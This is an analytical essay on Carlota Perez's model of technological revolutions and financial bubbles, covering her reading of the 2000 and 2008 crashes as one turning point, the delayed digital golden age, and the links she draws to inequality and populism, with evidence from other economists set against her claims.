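# Carlota Perez on the 2000 and 2008 crashes, the delayed digital golden age, and AI

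## Before 2008: Perez's model of technological revolutions

Carlota Perez is a Venezuelan economic historian of technology. She came to the subject while studying the oil industry in the 1970s, when she concluded that cheap microelectronics would replace cheap petroleum as the basis of economic growth. She has since held posts at Sussex, Cambridge and the London School of Economics. She is best known for her theory that every technological revolution goes through a financial bubble and a crash before it brings broad prosperity.

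Carlota Perez set out her model of technological revolutions in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). She uses it to explain the crashes of 2000 and 2008 as the midpoint crisis of the information and communications technology (ICT) revolution, which she dates from Intel's 1971 microprocessor. She argues that the prosperity that should have followed is overdue because governments never rebuilt the institutions it needs. She counts AI as a late part of the same revolution.

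### How one surge unfolds

Perez argues that a technological revolution begins roughly every half-century, and that two or three decades of turmoil then pass before most people benefit. She calls the spread of one revolution through the economy and society a great surge of development, and says it normally takes 50 to 60 years.

A surge begins while the previous one is running down. By then, engineers have made most of the improvements that the old technologies allow, markets are saturated, and productivity growth is slowing. Perez used household appliances as an example in an interview with the management magazine strategy+business (*Carlota Perez*, 2005). She said the refrigerator and the vacuum cleaner had been fantastic innovations, but by the 1970s the industry's novelties were the electric knife and the electric toothbrush. The appliance makers still earned plenty of money, but they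 did not know how to invest it in the appliances that semiconductors would make possible.

Meanwhile, other technologies have been maturing at the margins, as the transistor did in the 1950s. Then one product appears that is cheap and powerful enough for entrepreneurs to see what the whole group could do, an event Perez calls the big bang. The group is a revolution, rather than just a handful of fast-growing industries, because it brings a techno-economic paradigm, a set of best practices that firms in every other industry can learn. Alfred Sloan ran General Motors as a rigid hierarchy in which departments communicated only through their bosses, which was an advantage in his day. Perez thinks looser organisations do better with computers and networks.

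The first two or three decades of a technological revolution are the installation period. New firms compete with old ones, jobs disappear and income inequality grows. Perez splits the period into irruption, when the new industries are still isolated within a declining economy, and frenzy, when investors rush into them. She told strategy+business that by the 1980s the old economy had stagflation while companies in the new one were growing by 60 to 80 percent. Investors moved their money to the new economy as a result.

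Frenzy ends in a bubble. Investors buy shares to resell them rather than for the dividends, so prices stop reflecting what the companies earn. Perez considers the bubble partly useful because it funds infrastructure. Companies can't sell refrigerators where there is no electricity, but there is little reason to build a power plant until people have refrigerators. Rising share prices attract money for such networks anyway, because investors can profit from resale long before the networks earn anything. *Technological roots and structural implications of the double bubble* (Perez, 2009) cites estimates that railways took 7 percent of Britain's national income and nearly 55 percent of its fixed investment in 1847, at the peak of the railway mania. Builders finished many of those lines years after the share boom ended, and Britain kept them.

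The crash begins the turning point, a period of recession and political conflict. By then the networks exist, the new firms are large and the new way of working has become common sense, but suitable rules are missing. Regulation, finance, welfare and policy must then be rebuilt, a process Perez calls institutional recomposition. She expects the losses, exposed frauds and public anger to push politicians into it.

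If they succeed, a deployment period follows, another two or three decades in which the technology spreads across the whole economy. This is a golden age of steady growth whose gains reach most people. Perez divides this period, too, into two phases, synergy and maturity. In maturity, markets are again saturated, returns fall, and investors look for new uses for their idle money.

### Why finance leads, and why it has to give way

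Two kinds of capital drive the sequence: financial capital, which is mobile money invested for quick returns, and production capital, which is money committed to making and selling particular products over the long term. Managers of a mature industry have expertise in it and funds sunk in its plants. They will defend both, so they become conservative late in a surge. Financiers with liquid assets can move funds out of the old industries and into unproven ones. In Perez's account, the next revolution would stay at the margins without this movement of funds.

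By the end of the bubble the same mobility has become a problem. Financiers have grown used to controlling investment and to high returns every quarter, and company managers have learned to avoid long projects. Perez complained in 2005 that a chief executive who tried to carry out a three-year plan would be out of a job in three quarters. But the remaining work is slow, because firms in every ordinary industry have to re-equip and reorganise. They also need a mass market for what they make, and asset inflation weakens demand by enriching people who already own shares and houses while wages lag.

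In Perez's model, production capital has to take over from financial capital, and it can do so only if governments change the rules so that long-term investment pays better than speculation. She traces the recurring pattern to three features of capitalism: innovations arrive in clusters, financial and production capital pursue profit by different means, and institutions change far more slowly than competing firms do. A crash and a recession have to come before the rules change because institutions are slow to adapt and few legislators will restrain a boom while voters are enjoying it.

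The last step in Perez's model is a golden age, which can follow if the institutional adjustment succeeds. This condition keeps the theory from being deterministic, but it also makes it hard to refute, because Perez can attribute a missing golden age to politics without changing the model.

### The five surges

The table uses the dates Perez gave in 2009. Her 2002 book came out too early to cover the financial boom of the 2000s or the crash that ended it.

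| Revolution | Start and core country | Bubble | Crash | Golden age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Revolution | 1771, England | Canal mania | 1793 | Great British Leap |
| Steam and iron railways | 1829, UK | Railway mania | 1847 | Victorian Boom |
| Steel and heavy engineering | 1875, UK, USA and Germany | Several, in the infrastructure of world trade | 1890–93, in Argentina, Australia and elsewhere | Belle Époque (Europe), Progressive Era (USA) |
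| Automobile, oil and petrochemicals | 1908, USA | Roaring twenties | 1929 | Post-war boom |
| ICT | 1971, USA | Internet mania, then the financial boom of the 2000s | 2000 and 2007–08 | A global "Knowledge Society boom", with a question mark |

Each surge's starting year marks its "big bang", the event that began it. Richard Arkwright's mill began the first surge, the *Rocket* locomotive of the Liverpool–Manchester railway the second, Andrew Carnegie's Bessemer steel plant the third, Ford's Model T the fourth and Intel's chip the fifth.

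The spacing is less regular than "every half-century" suggests. Ford came 33 years after Carnegie, and Intel came 63 years after Ford. The model allows two to three decades for installation. The first four surges went from big bang to crash in 15 to 22 years, at or below the low end of that range, while ICT took 29 years to reach the crash of 2000. The steel surge fits the model least well, because its bubbles burst mostly in distant countries that London had financed, and its golden age overlapped with the installation of the car by more than a decade. Perez (2015), in *From long waves to great surges*, accepts all this and says that the regularity lies in the type of process more than in dates or durations.

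That is a fair answer, but it leaves only five cases, one of them unfinished. In a warm review for the economic-history site EH.Net, Roehner (2003) pointed out that five observations are too few for a mechanism with more than five parameters. Most of the book's six tables were qualitative, and he wanted tables of data. He also suggested enlarging the sample with revolutions inside single industries, such as nylon or the jet airliner. This would help statistically, but a change within one industry doesn't give the others a new paradigm, which is what Perez wants to explain.

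### Mass production, from Ford to the welfare state

Perez analyzes the mass production surge in the most detail and draws most of her lessons for the present from it.

In 1908 Ford brought out the Model T, a cheap car that ran on cheap petrol. According to Perez, J.P. Morgan, the great financier of the day, refused to invest in the Ford Motor Company because he thought the car was a toy for rich people. The story adds to her account of finance by showing that mobile money is not enough, since Morgan had as much of it as anyone. A new revolution also needs new financiers who have no stake in railways and steel.

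By the mid-1920s Americans saw the New York Stock Exchange as the engine of their economy, and widows, small farmers and bootblacks bought shares. The main technologies in the boom were cars, radio, aviation and electricity. Perez reports that in the years before the crash, shares of high-technology companies rose by more than 200 percent, while the exchange as a whole rose by 75 percent. Consumer credit, which would be part of the later golden age, was already visible. Edwin Seligman, an economist at Columbia University, studied the sale of cars by instalments and concluded in 1927 that consumer credit was opening a new chapter in economic life.

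The depression after 1929 was the longest and deepest of any surge, and Perez dates the American turning point from 1929 to 1943. She thinks it could have been shorter, because Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal contained the right sort of measures but American business leaders resisted it as communism. She told strategy+business that Germany moved faster. After 1933, Hitler brought government and business together in a mass-production economy of autobahns, cars and weapons, which then served war and mass extermination. The same technologies could support very different societies.

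In the West, the golden age began after the Second World War, during which businesses had seen how they could benefit from government demand. Governments then built welfare states and adopted the policies of John Maynard Keynes, who held that public spending should steady demand. The Marshall Plan and the Bretton Woods monetary system served a similar purpose internationally.

Perez explains how these institutions supported mass production, which needed millions of households to buy cars, refrigerators and washing machines on credit. Without unemployment insurance, she observes, buyers would have had to return many of these goods in every recession. Without recognised unions, wages would not have covered much beyond food and other basics. Mass taxation paid for government purchases, and laws separating savings, credit and investment steadied the banks. Between 1934 and 1946, she recalls,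 many economists believed high unemployment was inevitable because both farms and factories were shedding labour. The United States then entered its longest period of full employment. The arrangement worked until about 1970, when productivity stopped growing and Keynesian policy could not cope with inflation and unemployment at once.

World War II supplied the demand and much of the political agreement that the New Deal had failed to secure in peacetime, and nothing in Perez's model produces a war. Perez does not hide this, but it makes the case a weaker guide to what a crash and recession can achieve by themselves.

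### Great surges and Kondratiev waves

Journalists often introduce Perez as a long-wave theorist in the tradition of the Russian economist Nikolai Kondratiev, who argued in the 1920s that growth in capitalist economies rises and falls in cycles of about fifty years. The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter later tied these cycles to clusters of innovation, and Perez began in that tradition, working with the British economist Christopher Freeman.

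Perez abandoned Schumpeter's wave model because it did not fit the 1920s. Schumpeter's dating places the decade in the downswing of the third wave, but in the United States it was a time of high growth and financial boom, and manufacturers were already developing most of the technologies behind the prosperity of the 1950s. So Perez set aside the figures for gross domestic product (GDP) and looked at how far each set of technologies had spread. That spread follows an S-curve, slow at first, then steep, then flat, with a break in the steep part where the bubble bursts. Each surge has two periods of prosperity, a bubble before the break and a golden age after it, and successive surges overlap for years.

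Perez openly acknowledges that this change makes her model harder to test with statistics. Researchers can test long waves against long statistical series, but great surges are a historical narrative, based on the work of historians and the reports of contemporaries, which she searches for patterns that might have causes. Freeman notes in his preface to the book that GDP in some countries may have grown faster during a frenzy than in the deployment that followed. Rapid growth therefore does not show that a golden age has arrived, and slow growth is not decisive evidence that it has failed to. Judging her later claims requires looking at how steady the growth is and who gets it.

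### Where Perez placed ICT before 2008

The book put the turning point at the dot-com crash. Its epilogue, dated June 2002, is titled "The World at the Turning Point", and Stratechery, a technology newsletter, reads the introduction the same way. In her preface to the Spanish edition, dated June 2004, Perez wrote that the financial madness of the late twentieth century had done its job of installing the infrastructure, and that with the bubble gone it was time to choose a direction. Some readers thought the turning point had already passed, including Roehner, who in January 2003 took the model to mean that the synergy phase had begun.

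Wladawsky-Berger (2005), an IBM executive who heard Perez lecture in the summer of 2005, reported her view that the crash phase had not resolved itself. Investors were still chasing short-term gains, the rich were getting richer while the poor got poorer, and idle money was inflating assets such as housing. She told strategy+business that the NASDAQ collapse "was not big enough" to force the necessary changes, and she compared 2005 with the late 1930s rather than 1946. She thought investment opportunities and markets in China and India had spared rich countries a worse recession, but that a burst housing bubble or a hedge-fund failure in America, or a collapse in China, could still bring down the world economy.

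Sources differ on how clearly Perez foresaw the 2008 crash. Wladawsky-Berger (2009) remembered her arguing "vehemently", soon after the dot-com crash, that the real financial crash was still to come, but he wrote this after it had happened. Her statements from 2005 are more guarded. They list dangers, including housing, without saying when they might occur. The reasoning follows from her model, which holds that unregulated speculation will find a new object.

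In October 2007 the *New York Times* technology blog asked Perez about the latest rise in technology shares, and Nicholas Carr quoted her answers on his blog, Rough Type. She called the speculation "an echo of the previous tech bubble". Large technology companies were buying small ones at enormous prices. She said such consolidation was normal after a crash but should happen at bargain prices, and that new money had pushed prices up. Carr found her puzzled that the NASDAQ bubble had not cleared the decks as earlier ones had. She said that if financiers stayed in control, the golden age "may never arrive". The remarks Carr quoted did not mention mortgages.

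## 2009: the two crashes read as one turning point

In April 2009, seven months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, Perez revised her account of the turning point. Her 2002 book had placed it at the dot-com crash. In a working paper that the *Cambridge Journal of Economics* later published as "The double bubble at the turn of the century", she argued that the crashes of 2000 and 2007–08 were together the equivalent of the 1929 crash.

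The boom of the 1920s included both new technology and new finance. Americans bought technology shares and also put money into investment trusts, which pooled small savers' money to invest in the stock market. From 1927 to 1929, the value of new shares issued by financial companies grew much faster than the value of those issued by other companies. The crash then destroyed confidence in all of them at once. By contrast, technology shares crashed in 2000 and finance crashed in 2007.

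### Why the crash of 2000 brought no reform

After 2000, Perez argues, voters were not angry enough to push politicians into reform.

Perez goes too far in saying the losses stayed within NASDAQ, the exchange that specialised in technology companies. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 crisis, estimated that the fall in dot-com shares destroyed more than $8 trillion of paper wealth. By Perez's own figures, all American technology shares were worth little more than $5 trillion at the peak, so other shares must have fallen heavily too. But Bernanke (2012), in *Some Reflections on the Crisis and the Policy Response*, agrees with her that the damage was contained. He thinks this was because many types of investor shared the losses.

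The recession was also short. The Federal Reserve cut interest rates drastically and added liquidity after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the economy recovered before politicians came under much pressure. The many scandals broke at companies such as Enron, WorldCom and Tyco, which Perez places in the real economy rather than in finance. Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which dealt with corporate management, not bank supervision.

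The last part of her explanation concerns demand. In a typical post-bubble recession, incomes fall just when firms have built new capacity, so the firms lay off workers and incomes fall further. Banks that still have money to lend can't find creditworthy borrowers. After 2000, however, companies and banks could sell, invest and lend in China and the former Soviet bloc. Very low wages there made goods cheaper, so pay in rich countries bought more. Asian exporters invested much of their surplus in the United States, which helped Americans keep buying Asian exports. The same money fed housing bubbles that had begun during the Internet mania. Perez accepts that these global imbalances were a main cause of the later bust, but says they were also an essential part of the boom.

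### Two kinds of bubble

Perez treats the two booms as different kinds of bubble. She calls the Internet mania a major technology bubble, driven by "opportunity pull", in which investors chase the profits they expect from new technologies. The boom of the 2000s was, in her terms, an easy liquidity bubble, driven by "easy credit push", in which investors have cheap credit and look for something to buy with it. Prices become detached from the real economy in both kinds, but Perez distinguishes them by how much of the money goes into the new technologies.

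| Perez's evidence | Internet mania | Credit boom of the 2000s |
|---|---|---|
| Technology shares | Rose from 12% of US market value in 1997 to 35% at the peak | Roughly flat while other shares rose |
| ICT companies' part of all share flotations | 40–60% | About 20% |
| Financial companies' part of all share flotations | About 20% | 40–60% |
| Real interest rates | 6–7% | Lowest since the 1970s |

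The American stock market rose by more than 60 percent in the three years before the 2000 peak. By Perez's percentages, technology companies accounted for roughly three-quarters of that increase. In 2000, ICT companies made up 16 percent of listed securities but over 60 percent of turnover, about $14 trillion, more than 1.4 times that year's GDP. Average prices passed two hundred times earnings on the NASDAQ and reached almost thirty times earnings on the broader New York Stock Exchange.

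Interest rates are the best evidence for her distinction. Real interest rates in the late 1990s were higher than at any time since 1970 except the early 1980s, when the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation, yet the boom went ahead. In the late 1920s, too, brokers charged very high premiums on loans to buy shares, and investors paid them because they expected extraordinary returns.

Perez also uses a money-stock series that the economist Milton Friedman compiled to show how well monetary expansion had worked after the dot-com crash. The American money stock was 12 percent above its late-1990s average when NASDAQ collapsed and 50 percent above it in 2004. Four years of ordinary growth account for part of that increase, but cheap money was clearly easier to find in the 2000s. She finds it ironic that the policy Friedman praised led to another bubble.

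### The evidence for continuity

Despite these differences, Perez counts the two booms as one event, mainly because the credit boom relied on financial methods and computer systems that bankers had developed in the preceding decades, especially during the Internet mania.

Perez traces collateralised debt obligations, which turned subprime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with weak credit) into tradable securities, back to the Brady bonds, which did something similar with developing countries' debts after the defaults of the 1980s. Computers let bankers design such instruments quickly and trade them across borders at any hour. Eventually, Perez says, even the heads of the banks could not supervise what their firms were doing. She thinks investors also transferred their faith in technology to finance and came to believe that clever software had eliminated risk.

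Her most striking figures are for interest-rate and currency derivatives, contracts whose value depends on interest rates or exchange rates. The outstanding amount grew by 457 percent between 1994 and 2000 and by 452 percent between 2001 and 2007. By then it had reached a nominal $382 trillion, about seven times world GDP.

The two growth rates are almost identical, but that gives her argument little support. If derivatives grew by about a third every year through a technology boom and then a housing boom, their growth may have had little to do with either. Nominal amounts also greatly exceed what the parties stand to lose. And the series leaves out credit default swaps, which insure lenders against default and nearly destroyed the insurer AIG in 2008.

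Perez's comparison of credit with investment is more persuasive. In 1947 private fixed investment in the United States was 80 percent larger than the flow of money through credit markets, and in 1969 it was still about 40 percent larger. Credit flows then outpaced investment in bursts during the 1980s and 1990s, and rose sharply in the 2000s. This fits her view that the credit boom extended an existing shift towards finance. But that shift could have had causes other than the microprocessor, such as deregulation.

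Mortgage lending offers a more direct test, because computers transformed it. Foote, Loewenstein and Willen (2019), in *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015*, used American loan records and household surveys to find out when this happened and what effects it had. In the early 1990s some lenders tried to program computers with the rules their staff applied, such as a ceiling on monthly payments relative to income. This was difficult because staff relied on intuition in marginal cases. Other firms fitted statistical models to large numbers of past loans and found that credit scores predicted default well, while the ratio of payments to income added little predictive power.

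Lenders therefore began to approve larger loans for people with low current incomes. Foote and colleagues cite a self-employed woman in Georgia who earned $19,000 a year and got approval in three days for a mortgage on a $105,500 house. Young graduates gained most because they could expect their incomes to rise.

During the housing boom of the 2000s, the average size of new mortgages rose in proportion at every income level, whereas a further loosening of the income rules should have raised it mainly for poorer borrowers. Foote and colleagues conclude that credit expanded because people expected house prices to keep rising, and that lenders relaxed their standards in response. Computers had changed mortgage lending years earlier, so they can't explain why the boom came when it did. Perez puts more weight on how bankers packaged and traded the loans afterwards, which this evidence doesn't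 cover.

### 2008 as a credit crisis

Bernanke explains 2008 without any technological cycle. He starts by asking why the housing crash led to a global crisis when the dot-com crash, which destroyed more paper wealth, led to a mild recession. Subprime mortgages outstanding in 2007 came to well under $1 trillion, and world stock markets sometimes lose more in a day than investors lost on these loans in the whole crisis. The fall in house prices destroyed nearly $7 trillion of paper wealth, but much of that loss came after September 2008.

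Bernanke points to who bore the losses and how they had borrowed. Mortgage losses fell heavily on banks, brokers and investment vehicles that had little capital of their own. Many belonged to the shadow banking system, the firms and markets that do the work of banks without deposit insurance or a bank's access to the central bank. They paid for long-term assets with short-term loans, which they had to keep renewing.

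One source of such loans was the repo market, where a borrower hands over securities as collateral and receives slightly less cash than they are worth. When lenders grew nervous about the collateral, they offered less cash for it or stopped lending. Borrowers then had to sell securities into a falling market. Those sales pushed prices down further, which weakened everyone who held similar securities and made lenders even more nervous. Bernanke calls this a "classic financial panic", much like the bank runs of earlier centuries. He left monetary policy for another occasion, so we can't tell from his speech how far the Federal Reserve's low interest rates had contributed to the boom.

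Longer records also point to credit. In *Credit Booms Gone Bust*, Schularick and Taylor (2012) found that credit growth was a powerful predictor of financial crises in 14 countries from 1870 to 2008. With Òscar Jordà, they compared the costs of different bubbles in VoxEU's *Policy response to asset price bubbles*. After a house-price bubble fuelled by credit, advanced economies took more than five years on average to regain their previous peak output. Share bubbles did less damage after the Second World War, although they were worse when credit had been growing fast. On this evidence, a mild recession after 2000 and a severe one after 2008 are about what one would expect from a share bubble and a mortgage bubble, even if the two were unrelated.

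The financial historians William Quinn and John Turner treat the 2000 and 2008 crashes as separate. In *The Bubble Triangle*, the opening chapter of their book *Boom and Bust*, they argue that every bubble needs assets that are easy to trade, plentiful money or credit, and speculation. Either a new technology or a government policy can set one off. They list twelve major bubbles or groups of bubbles since 1719, six of which led to financial crises. Only two of those six, the railway mania and the boom of the 1920s, centred on new technologies. Perez would dispute part of this count, because she includes the Australian crash of the 1890s in the steel surge. Still, the list shows that serious financial crises often happen without a technology bubble.

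Perez accepts much of the argument that credit caused the 2008 crash. In *After crisis*, an essay for the website openDemocracy, she names low interest rates and Asian savings among the immediate causes, but says that lasting solutions depend on finding the fundamental ones. In Perez and Rutherford's *Financial bubbles and economic crises*, an interview for the journal *Soundings*, she calls the boom of the 2000s "a typical easy credit bubble", but also "the direct result of the unfinished business of the regulators". This point about regulation is her best reply to the credit accounts, which explain how the panic spread, because it explains why financiers were still free to build up such risks after one crash had already exposed their excesses.

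Bernanke's account partly supports her. He describes large gaps in regulation: many shadow banks had no regulatory limit on their borrowing, and no agency was responsible for the stability of the whole system. But reformers in 2001 might not have closed those gaps. The dot-com losses had not passed through the repo market or the mortgage vehicles, so they had little reason to look there.

Perez also replies that the Internet made possible the globalisation of the 1990s and 2000s, and with it the Asian surpluses that supplied much of the cheap credit. This is a better link to the ICT revolution than the growth of derivatives, and it helps explain how the credit boom became so large and global. But it does not show that a technological revolution tends to cause a credit and housing crash after its own bubble has burst, and none of the four earlier surges in her table includes such a sequence.

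By her own definition, then, the boom of the 2000s was not a major technology bubble, yet she lists the "double bubble" as the fifth. She does so mostly because she expected the 2008 crash to lead to the political changes that the 2000 crash had not. The pairing therefore depends a good deal on what governments did next. It also extends the installation period to 37 years.

### What Perez expected after 2008

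Perez wrote in 2009 that there could be "little doubt" the new crash was likely to bring institutional recomposition. This time the frauds and failures were in finance itself, and ordinary producers and consumers could see they were its victims. She told Rutherford the turning point had "really arrived", although she expected more bubbles to burst before it was over, including hedge funds, private equity and Shanghai housing.

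Perez gave no date for the golden age. Green (2009), in *The global crisis is an unavoidable moment in a technology long wave*, summarised a talk Perez gave that June and noted that earlier interruptions had lasted up to 13 years. Perez was then counting from 2000, so on the same schedule a golden age would have begun by about 2013.

In *After crisis* she said governments had to rescue the banks and keep large employers such as the carmakers alive, because mass bankruptcies would deepen the recession. New financial rules would follow, and they had to make complex instruments transparent and apply worldwide. She compared purely national regulation to taming a wild horse in the street while the cowboys stay indoors and throw their ropes through the windows.

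But Perez thought financial regulation would achieve very little on its own. Governments also had to favour long-term investment, for example with a high tax on short-term capital gains that would fall to zero for assets held for five years. She also liked a proposal for a tariff on oil whenever the price dropped below $60 a barrel, with the revenue going to alternative energy. She wanted strict environmental rules too, because they would force companies to redesign most products and production methods, which would create investment and jobs as cars and suburban homes had after the war.

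She was less sure that politicians would do any of this. She warned in the 2009 paper that resistance from finance could be "particularly formidable". Financiers had gained great influence over political leaders during the boom, and their business was now too global for any one government to control. She took some comfort from history. In 1910 the Marxist economist Rudolf Hilferding had concluded that bankers and industrialists had merged their interests and brought the state under their control, yet finance did not lead the economy from the 1930s to the 1970s.

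In Perez's model, the big companies of the new technology should take over from finance. General Motors could once claim that what was good for the company was good for America, and she thought the ICT giants could now say the same about the world economy. In 2009 she saw no sign that they were challenging the financiers for leadership.

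## 2010 to 2025: the missing golden age, inequality and populism

Perez received the Kondratiev medal in Moscow in 2012. In her article for the occasion, *Technological Revolutions and the Role of Government in Unleashing Golden Ages* (2012), she still expected a shift from finance to production soon. She wrote that after the crashes of NASDAQ and the banks, "the pendulum is ready to swing back". Her chart of the five surges dated the start of the current turning point to 2007 and marked its end with "???".

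In a 2010 interview listed on her website, Perez warned of "a gilded age instead of a Golden Age", and in 2012 she wrote that the future might be "golden, gilded or recessive".

### Waiting for a big enough crisis

By August 2017 the golden age had still not begun. In strategy+business' roundtable *Are We on the Verge of a New Golden Age?*, the editor noted that the current surge and its crisis were already the longest in Perez's record. Perez answered that even the worst of 2008 had not frightened enough decision makers. She said banks had then stopped lending to ordinary businesses, which they thought risky, and gone back to speculating in bonds and derivatives, while governments chose austerity. She named three catastrophes that might still force leaders to act: demagogues taking power in more countries, a third financial crash, or a climate disaster such as a hurricane hitting New York.

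In 2017 Perez published a series of posts, *Second Machine Age or Fifth Technological Revolution?*, in reply to Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, who had argued that computers were starting a second machine age. She thought the present was more like the 1840s, the 1890s and the 1930s, when earlier revolutions were halfway through. By 2019, after two frenzies and no golden age, she was stressing the comparison with the 1930s. "I see the present as the 1930s", she wrote on Twitter, in a post that Stratechery quotes.

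The pandemic looked as if it might prompt the reforms that the 2008 crash had not. In *A Sustainable Golden Age Could Lie Ahead* (2021), Perez wrote that COVID-19 had exposed inequality and reminded companies how much they relied on government. States paid wages and something close to a basic income, which had been unthinkable a year earlier. But these were emergency measures, and governments ended them as the crisis passed.

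Perez has not settled on a name for this long delay. Her 2022 essay on it has "installation period" in its title, but in the text she says the ICT revolution is stuck either there or in the turning point. In *What Is AI's Place in History?* (2024), she put ICT in the middle of its diffusion and at the threshold of a golden age. In Lebdioui's interview *A Conversation with Carlota Perez*, published in *Development and Change* in October 2025, she spoke of "this long installation period" but also said the world was now at the turning point. She said both were the longest on record.

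The difference between installation and the turning point matters because Perez's model implies opposite policies for them. During installation the state should stand back while financiers pay for experiments, and at the turning point it should take charge. Perez has consistently advised the state to take charge since 2009, so by "installation" she seems to mean that finance is still in control. But the loose dating makes it hard to say when her forecast of a golden age would have failed. By 2025 the ICT surge was 54 years old, about the normal length of a whole surge.

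### Six reasons for the delay

Perez addressed the delay directly in "A long delayed golden age", a June 2022 blog essay for an institute at University College London. The futurist Andrew Curry summarised it that month in *Innovation* (2022), an issue of his newsletter Just Two Things, listing six reasons for the delay. On her *Articles and Blogs* page, Perez attributes three of them to the nature of the revolution and three to its context.

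ICT mechanises mental work, whereas earlier revolutions mechanised manual work. It is also spreading across the whole world, which is more complicated than spreading through a few leading countries. Its infrastructure came late too. The steam surge began with a railway, but the ICT surge began with a chip, more than twenty years before the commercial Internet.

These reasons could explain slow diffusion, but it isn't clear that diffusion was slow. Curry points to figures for Internet use that follow an ordinary S-curve, and by 2021 more than four billion people were online. The point about infrastructure also leaves little delay to explain. If the installation period began in the mid-1990s and lasted 20 to 30 years, it would have ended between 2015 and 2025, and the dot-com crash would have come only about five years after it began.

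The contextual reasons Perez gives for the delay are ageing leaders, China and finance. People live longer, so politicians and executives keep their posts into their 70s and even 80s, and the generation that grew up with computers has to wait to replace them.

Perez counts China as one of the two main causes of the delay. Digital Economy Dispatch's *Why is Digital Transformation Taking So Long?* (2022), another summary of the essay, describes China as a new source of manual labour. Her argument at the 2017 roundtable may explain why this would delay a golden age. In the 1950s, companies that paid high wages and taxes got much of the money back when workers and governments bought their products. Once both production and customers had moved abroad, low wages at home no longer hurt business in the same way. This is the most useful of the six reasons because it explains why employers might not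 accept a new version of the post-war bargain even after a severe crisis.

The other main cause is finance. Perez calls its separation from production "the most acute impediment" to a golden age. Investors put money into assets such as cryptocurrencies instead of new production. Rising asset prices cause what she calls "differential inflation", which makes asset owners richer and salary earners poorer.

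Durand (2025) supports the first half of this claim. Durand expected to find that the financial system had shrunk in the 2010s, but found that central banks had kept it growing by buying assets. Post-pandemic inflation halted the expansion, and financial assets then fell relative to GDP. So the obstacle Perez considered the worst was beginning to shrink at about the time she described it. Her claim about salaries is shakier. UFM's *Capital versus Labor* recounts the economist Martin Feldstein's argument that wages alone are misleading and that workers' total compensation is the better measure. Salary earners may have fallen behind asset owners without becoming poorer in real terms.

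Perez gives six reasons for the golden age's delay, which is a lot, and she could have foreseen most of them. ICT was already global and concerned with mental work when she made her forecasts in 2002 and 2009. Her website's page for her next book, *The Social Shaping of Technological Revolutions*, still lists the unusual length of the process as a research question.

### What governments did before earlier golden ages

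That book is about the role of the state. Perez told Lebdioui she had found in her research that the governments of leading countries made major changes in three areas to bring about each golden age.

Governments gave investors a direction by writing policy and regulation that favoured particular uses of the new technology. This required sufficient public revenue and a competent civil service. After 1945, governments directed investment towards suburban housing and the Cold War.

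They restrained the powerful, which for Perez includes regulating monopolies and making finance serve production again, as well as a stable international order and some agreement among national elites.

Above all, governments in earlier golden ages served the common good by reversing the inequality of the installation years through welfare and by investing in health, education, science and infrastructure. Perez attributes this to businesses' need for customers rather than to kindness. Each golden age supplied those customers by bringing another group into a comfortable life: the urban middle class in the Victorian boom, highly skilled workers in the Belle Époque and blue-collar workers after 1945. Business leaders even tolerated a top income tax rate above 90 percent under President Eisenhower, a Republican.

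The three areas are so broad that almost any active government would have done something in each of them. To show that action in these areas causes golden ages, Perez would need to find turning points where governments neglected them and prosperity did not follow, and the current turning point is her only possible example.

Perez now wants growth that is "smart, green, fair and global". In a 2016 article that Wladawsky-Berger quotes, she called for policies to "tilt the playing field strongly towards green growth". She does not regard green technology as a revolution, because expertise in solar power doesn't carry over to wind in the way that knowledge of microchips helps with software and networks. Private investors developed ICT as a group of technologies without prompting, but for this reason they won't do the same for green technology. Solar panels became cheap because Germany guaranteed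 a profitable price for the electricity and China then subsidised the manufacturers.

She uses "global" to mean moving the production of consumer goods to poorer countries. China and the West now compete for the same customers, but newly industrialising countries would need equipment, infrastructure and high-tech services from both. She also wants companies to rent out refrigerators and washing machines built to last for decades, and to employ people to maintain and recycle them.

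Perez dismisses the European Green Deal and America's Inflation Reduction Act as "isolated patches". A car may be the only asset a poor family owns, so she thinks environmentalists should have started with home insulation and cheap rented appliances instead of electric cars. French drivers in yellow vests blocked roads over fuel taxes. Perez says people must come to desire a green way of life, and that governments can't produce the change through guilt or fear. The comparison with the post-war boom is weakest here, because families after 1945 already wanted a house and a car.

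### From lost jobs to populist leaders

Perez traces populism to the jobs, skills and regional industries lost during the installation period, and to public anger when governments rescue the banks after a crash.

Perez describes the people who turn to populists at this point as "not the poor but the impoverished". They have lost a future they once expected and want it back, which explains the slogans about making America great *again* and taking *back* control. At the 2017 roundtable she contrasted these voters with the hippies of the 1960s, who were affluent enough to complain about consumerism and look for something new.

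Populist leaders make this resentment legitimate, and some, such as Hitler, simply exploit it. He promised to avenge the losers, blamed the Jews and pursued his own power. Franklin Roosevelt appealed to the same kind of discontent in his "fireside chats" on the radio, which Perez calls the social medium of the 1930s, and then improved people's lives. Perez sees populism as a sign that institutions need rebuilding. She told Lebdioui that unrest and populism produce the leaders who eventually start the golden age.

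Perez hopes for that last step more than she explains how it would happen. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), the historian Adam Tooze warns that analogies of this kind tend to imply, without saying so, that things will end well. He argues that comparisons with fascism are comforting because fascism lost, and that calling the present an interregnum implies a new order is on its way. Perez still offers the 1930s as grounds for optimism, despite the war that followed.

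### Evidence on voters and incomes

The link between financial crashes and angry voters is well supported. In *Going to Extremes* (2016), Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch studied more than 800 elections in 20 advanced economies since 1870. After a financial crisis, the far-right share of the vote rose by about 30 percent on average, for example from 10 percent to 13. Ordinary recessions had no similar effect.

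This partly fits Perez's sequence. But many of the crises had nothing to do with a technology bubble, so voters may react to failed banks and bailouts regardless of which technology is spreading. The upheaval after those crises was also mostly temporary, whereas populists were still winning elections in 2024, sixteen years after Lehman Brothers failed. Perez's theory explains this persistence better than one based on the crisis alone, because if the anger comes from decades of lost jobs and skills that no government has remedied, it should last.

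Other scholars attribute populism to culture. Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart, in *Cultural Backlash* (2019), argue that older and less educated voters are reacting against decades of increasingly liberal values. Poland fits this explanation better than it fits Perez's. It was the only country in the European Union to avoid a recession in 2009, and incomes had been rising for years, yet in 2015 Poles gave a parliamentary majority to Law and Justice, a nationalist and socially conservative party.

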